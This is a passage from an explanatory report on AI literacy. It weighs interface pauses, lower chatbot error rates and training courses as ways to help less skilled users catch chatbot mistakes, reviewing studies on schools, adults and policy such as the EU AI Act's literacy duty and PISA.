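A pause may also lead people to reject good suggestions. Across all the meals, people removed the correct food about as often with a pause (57%) as without one (56%). Since the AI was right three times in four, those averages imply that when its suggestion was good, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a pause and 72% without one. At those rates, a pause before every answer raises overall accuracy only if more than about one answer in five is wrong, which is more than people should expect from a good chatbot on everyday questions. The estimate is rough, because the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance or rounding, and it treats every mistake as equally serious. It still favours saving pauses for answers about things like deadlines and doses, where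 mistakes can be serious. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using pauses only where software predicts that they will help.

Companies may hesitate even then, because people handled the faulty suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A pause also helps only people who already know something relevant. Thirty seconds might be long enough for a paralegal to remember the rule on federal deadlines, but the woman with the court papers did not know it. She would have gained more from an instruction to find the deadline printed on her summons and type it in before continuing.

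### Making fewer errors

The alternative is to make the chatbot wrong less often without changing the user's habits. The table below compares that with the feature from the start of this section, for 100 answers of which 10 are wrong.

| | Errors missed by skilled users | Errors missed by others | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| With the feature | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| With half as many errors | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

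Skilled users benefit equally from both changes, but less skilled users benefit far more from the second, halving the errors. To get the same benefit by catching errors, they would have to raise their catch rate from 30% to 65%, and none of the interface experiments described here produced a gain that large. Halving the errors would still leave less skilled users missing 1.75 times as many as skilled users, but it would remove more harm from the people who suffer most of it.

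This argument holds only if the errors that disappear are representative of all errors. A lay reader gains little if developers mainly remove absurd mistakes she would have caught anyway. The argument also covers only false answers, and much of the harm to less skilled users has other causes. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, more knowledgeable chatbots would have helped people very little, because most of the losses came from symptoms people didn't mention and from how they chose among the chatbot's suggestions. For problems like these, a chatbot that asks for the missing symptoms and ends with one clear recommendation should help more than one that knows more medicine.

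Better models don't reach everyone at the same time either. In August 2026, an OpenAI update cut errors on some prompts by about 60% on its more expensive plans and 30% on the free one. If the skilled users in the table had one of the expensive plans and the others had the free one, a similar update would leave the skilled users missing 1.6 errors and the others 4.9. Both groups would miss fewer errors, but the gap would grow from 3 errors to 3.3, and the less skilled would miss about three times as many as the skilled.

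## Whether training can close the gap

People get access to better models at different times and prices, but someone who learns to check an answer can do it with any chatbot. To narrow the gap, a course has to raise people's skill as measured by a test, not just how they rate their own skill. The gain has to last after the course ends and carry over to new questions, and the people who start with the least skill have to gain the most.

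Training can help everyone without closing the gap. Suppose skilled users miss four of every ten wrong answers and other users miss seven. A course that adds 20 percentage points to everyone's catch rate leaves them missing two and five. The gap is still three errors, and the less skilled now miss 2.5 times as many as the skilled, up from 1.75 times.

### Teaching pupils to leave the page

A Stanford group watched professional fact-checkers beat historians at evaluating websites by quickly leaving doubtful ones, and then turned that habit into school lessons. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the lessons in an urban school district. High-school teachers took a training course and then taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government class. The researchers had pupils evaluate online sources before and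 after, comparing 271 who had the lessons with 228 in matched classes who did not. The pupils who had the lessons became significantly better at judging credibility.

Ordinary teachers gave these lessons, so other districts could probably copy them. Because the class was compulsory, the lessons reached pupils who would never have signed up for a course on evaluating websites. But a statistically significant gain can be small. Most pupils in Stanford's national test failed most of the tasks, so a class could improve a good deal and still do badly. An average gain also doesn't show whether the weakest pupils caught up, and a test at the end of a course can't show whether pupils still leave a page to check it a year later, when no teacher has set the task.

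Breakstone and colleagues taught the same strategies in an online college course that students took in their own time. Online lessons are cheaper to spread than teacher training, but a college course doesn't reach people who don't go to college.

These trials predate ChatGPT, so they couldn't test whether pupils who learn to check a website's claims elsewhere would do the same with a chatbot's answers. The habit could carry over, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

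### Two hours on how chatbots fail

French researchers have tested a workshop about chatbots. An earlier study, *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), found that middle-school pupils using ChatGPT for science problems often failed to pick good prompts or challenge poor answers. Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling a good prompt from a vague one.

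Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The pupils did not practise on the questions used in the later test.

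Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked through six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts contained all the information the chatbot required and half left out something important, but the pupils weren't told this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and could ask follow-up questions before answering in their own words.

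| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Together, the second and third rows imply that pupils who had not attended the workshop used an incomplete prompt and asked nothing further about 48% of the time, compared with about 21% for those who had. That is a large change in behaviour for two hours of teaching. Scores improved much less, by about a third of a standard deviation, and both groups scored a little above half marks.

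The workshop may not have made pupils better at noticing incomplete prompts. Their sensitivity to the difference between complete and incomplete prompts (d′) was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop instead taught pupils to act on doubts they already had, by rewriting the prompt or asking again. If so, pupils who already had the right doubts would gain most. Scores varied more among trained pupils (a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with 3.0), but this could also be due to chance. The researchers collected no information on family background, so the trial can't show who gained.

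The groups may also have differed from the start, because the school's timetable decided which classes attended. About a quarter of the pupils who took the workshop, 27 in all, were absent for the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The trial covered prompting and judging an answer but deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, the skill that would have saved the woman with the court papers.

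### More suspicion, less skill

A short text is much cheaper than a workshop, but it can make people more suspicious of AI without making them better at judging its answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. A randomly chosen half spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT answer they could accept or reject. Half of these answers were wrong.

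| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Made the right choice overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The text did not significantly change how often pupils accepted wrong answers, but it made them reject significantly more right ones. With so few pupils, the fall in d′ may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Pupils who had read the full text nevertheless felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

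Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. They solved the puzzle in only 22 of 69 such cases, although the puzzles were meant for children four or five years younger. Similarly, someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer about a legal deadline still needs a source for the right date.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, so such texts don't always fail. They point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

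Telling adults to be sceptical didn't help in a German experiment. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had people sort geometric shapes into categories and decide whether pictures were real or AI-generated, with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate for part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to Paderborn University's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, the instruction had hardly any effect on how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse. Participants did notice when the advice got worse and trusted it less, and their trust did not fully return when the advice improved. People seem to have learned more from seeing the errors than from a general warning. Outside a laboratory, though, chatbot users often never find out that an answer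 was wrong.

A more specific warning worked better against a different danger, political persuasion by chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively cut the change in people's beliefs by about half, and did not significantly lower their trust in generative AI in general. But the experiments measured how far people's beliefs moved, not whether their final beliefs were more accurate. Resistance is reasonable when someone has told a chatbot to persuade you, but the same resistance to an ordinary answer about a medicine would usually be a mistake.

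Information about risks may also do more for people who already understand AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, such information lowered people's trust in chatbots but didn't, overall, make them more confident about when to rely on one. Those who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge did become more confident in their decisions, though they may not have made better ones. Those who scored lower lost more trust, with no corresponding change in confidence, and people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. Information that makes some people surer what to do and only worries others is a poor way to close a gap.

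Courses for adults often measure success by asking people how much they have learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of 313 American adults recruited online, some participants played the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both sets of materials discussed its limits. Higher self-ratings are weak evidence of skill. The French pupils' self-ratings were unrelated to their scores on the science problems (a correlation of 0.01), and in an Aalto University study, adults who thought they understood AI well overestimated their results by more.

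Much longer training doesn't make people immune to wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors who had taken AI training diagnosed cases with a chatbot's advice. They did worse when some of the advice was wrong than when all of it was right, even though they were working in their own subject and had been warned about the tool. Every doctor had the training, so the trial doesn't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

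### Whether the gains last

Two days is a short time in which to form a habit, and Clerc and colleagues don't claim that one formed. A longer experiment suggests that using an AI as the teacher may even backfire. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. They were much more accurate during the discussions, but over four weeks their accuracy on the new items fell by 7.7 percentage points from each session to the next, or about 15 points over the three sessions. Their accuracy before each discussion also fell, by 3.5 points a session, so changes in the items or in people's effort may explain part of the decline. The paper suggests that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness may explain the rest.

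The chatbot gave participants the right answer each time, so they had little need to work out how to find it themselves. The French workshop had pupils predict, judge and revise, which is closer to what they would have to do alone. Practice may plausibly produce longer-lasting gains than correction for this reason, but nobody has compared the two over a year. Employer training is "typically one-and-done", according to J.P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester in ITPro's *What are the minimum skills for AI use?*. He argues that workers need repeated practice because AI keeps changing.

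### What schools, governments and AI companies teach

American schools have moved from banning chatbots to showing pupils the mistakes chatbots make. AP's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* describes a training day for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, in August 2026. The instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world, and it labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". She recommended the demonstration for teaching children not to trust these tools too much.

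The lesson is memorable, but it may teach the wrong thing, because any pupil can see that a map with a country called "Sopth" is wrong. The errors that hurt people look right, such as thirty days instead of twenty-one. A pupil who learns that AI mistakes are ridiculous might be less careful with a plausible answer. Charleston's course for pupils goes further, with examples of invented studies, and advises them to "always verify any factual information". That is the right advice, but most people have trouble knowing where to do so. AP's report gives no test results for the course.

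The UK skills coalition FutureDotNow has recommended adding four AI skills to the government's Essential Digital Skills Framework, which sets out what adults need to be able to do online. ITPro lists them as understanding AI, communicating with it effectively (prompting), evaluating its output critically (spotting errors and cross-checking) and using it responsibly. Rose Luckin, who runs the consultancy EDUCATE Ventures Research, told ITPro that she had sat through a session that spent 45 minutes on prompts and did not cover why models confabulate. She considers evaluation the skill most worth investing in.

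Luckin's own method for it has strengths and weaknesses. Her "wobble test" has users ask the chatbot for sources, challenge details and see whether the answer holds up, all without consulting anything outside the conversation. She also recommends confirming that references exist, which catches only invented ones. Her third suggestion, to practise on real tasks in a subject the learner knows, fits the evidence that knowledge of the subject helps people spot errors. The need for that knowledge also limits what any general course can achieve. An afternoon of training can't teach a care worker tax law, but it could teach him to find the tax authority's page on his credit in ten minutes instead of an hour. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, that alone would justify many more of his checks.

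AI companies offer their own courses, and their interests differ from those of their users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train schools to use their tools, according to AP. OpenAI's *Ensuring AI use in education leads to opportunity* (2026) describes certificates it is piloting at Arizona State University and the California State University system, and free materials for community colleges. The company wants to solve the problem that even advanced student users do "roughly 90% to 99%" less with ChatGPT than its heaviest users.

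OpenAI, which sells AI, measures this gap by how much people use it. A student who uses ChatGPT 90% less than a heavy user would have to use it ten times as much to catch up. If ChatGPT's error rate and the share of errors she caught stayed the same, she would miss ten times as many errors. She would also get ten times as many right answers, so she might well be better off. But a course can succeed by OpenAI's measure without improving anyone's ability to notice a mistake. The company also reports that students with its university version use more of ChatGPT's abilities than free users do. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effects of having a better product and attending a university that pays for it. OpenAI does say that checking results is one of the things students practise with its coding tools.

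### Who gets taught

Britain's universities have nearly closed the gap in access to AI among their students, but not the gap in teaching. The Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates used AI. More than two thirds consider AI skills essential, but fewer than half feel supported by their lecturers, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. A third had no experience of AI when they arrived at university. Students from wealthier households use it more often, and humanities students feel particularly unsupported. The Russell Group, made up of large, mostly selective research universities, is now the most likely to encourage students to use AI.

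Groups that receive different amounts of encouragement may not differ in skill, and practice without guidance doesn't guarantee skill either. In a case study in the HEPI report, medical students at Queen Mary University of London who used AI in clinical exercises without any human feedback did worst and felt most confident. Aston University made AI training compulsory in every programme. This at least avoids the usual problem with voluntary courses, that the keenest people enrol first, as may have happened in the Italian survey.

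Students may also be learning AI skills in an unusual order. Oliveira, English and colleagues (2026), in *The GenAI Skill Bypass*, asked 158 university students, academics and other staff to rate their own AI skills, then ranked the skills by difficulty for each group. Academics followed the expected path from basic understanding to creative work, but students often reported advanced creation skills before they had the basic concepts. The two groups' difficulty rankings correlated at only 0.19. Oliveira and colleagues worry that fluent prompting hides weak understanding. They may be right, but these are self-ratings, and making something with a chatbot may be easier than explaining how one works.

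All of these people are at university, and there is much less evidence below that level. Forrester found that the share of office-type workers in five countries who scored high on its measure of AI understanding, skills and ethics rose only from 12% to 16% between 2024 and 2025. It has no such survey of front-line workers, such as shop or warehouse staff, but assumes that they are further behind. AP reports concern that poorer American school districts can't afford extensive training. Utah has trained over 7,000 teachers, almost a third of its public-school total, and an eight-person team gave more than 150 sessions in rural and urban areas. A healthcare company paid for that with a $500,000 grant, which poor districts elsewhere can't count on.

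### The EU's literacy duty

The European Union's AI Act might have given workers a right to such training, but lawmakers weakened the provision in 2026. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* explains that the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage literacy. The European Parliament objected in March 2026 and proposed a softer duty, which became law almost word for word, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

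Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation, the old duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. The Commission must publish examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

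Companies must still consider their staff's education and experience when they decide what training to offer, which should in principle favour the people who know least. But nobody has to check whether the staff learned anything. A company could probably comply by giving staff a text much like the one that made Estonian pupils reject more correct answers. The duty also never covered people who use a chatbot for themselves, so it doesn't help the woman with the court papers or anyone who is retired or out of work.

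### A test for fifteen-year-olds

Most of the courses in use have never been evaluated by testing what their students can do. For schoolchildren, that may change in 2029, when PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, adds an assessment of media and AI literacy. The first draft of its framework, in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), covers four areas: analysing and evaluating content, creating it, taking part and collaborating online, and acting ethically and responsibly. Pupils will do an hour of tasks, then spend a few minutes answering questions about themselves.

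The OECD and the European Commission have also written a guide to what schools should teach about AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*, the guide sets out 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

PISA already records parents' education and occupation, so the new test could show how far skill with AI follows family background in each country. But a combined score could hide this, because a pupil might create well with AI and evaluate it badly, as Oliveira and colleagues' students may do. The results would be most useful if the OECD reported the evaluation tasks separately, with the share of false claims pupils caught and the share of true claims they wrongly rejected.
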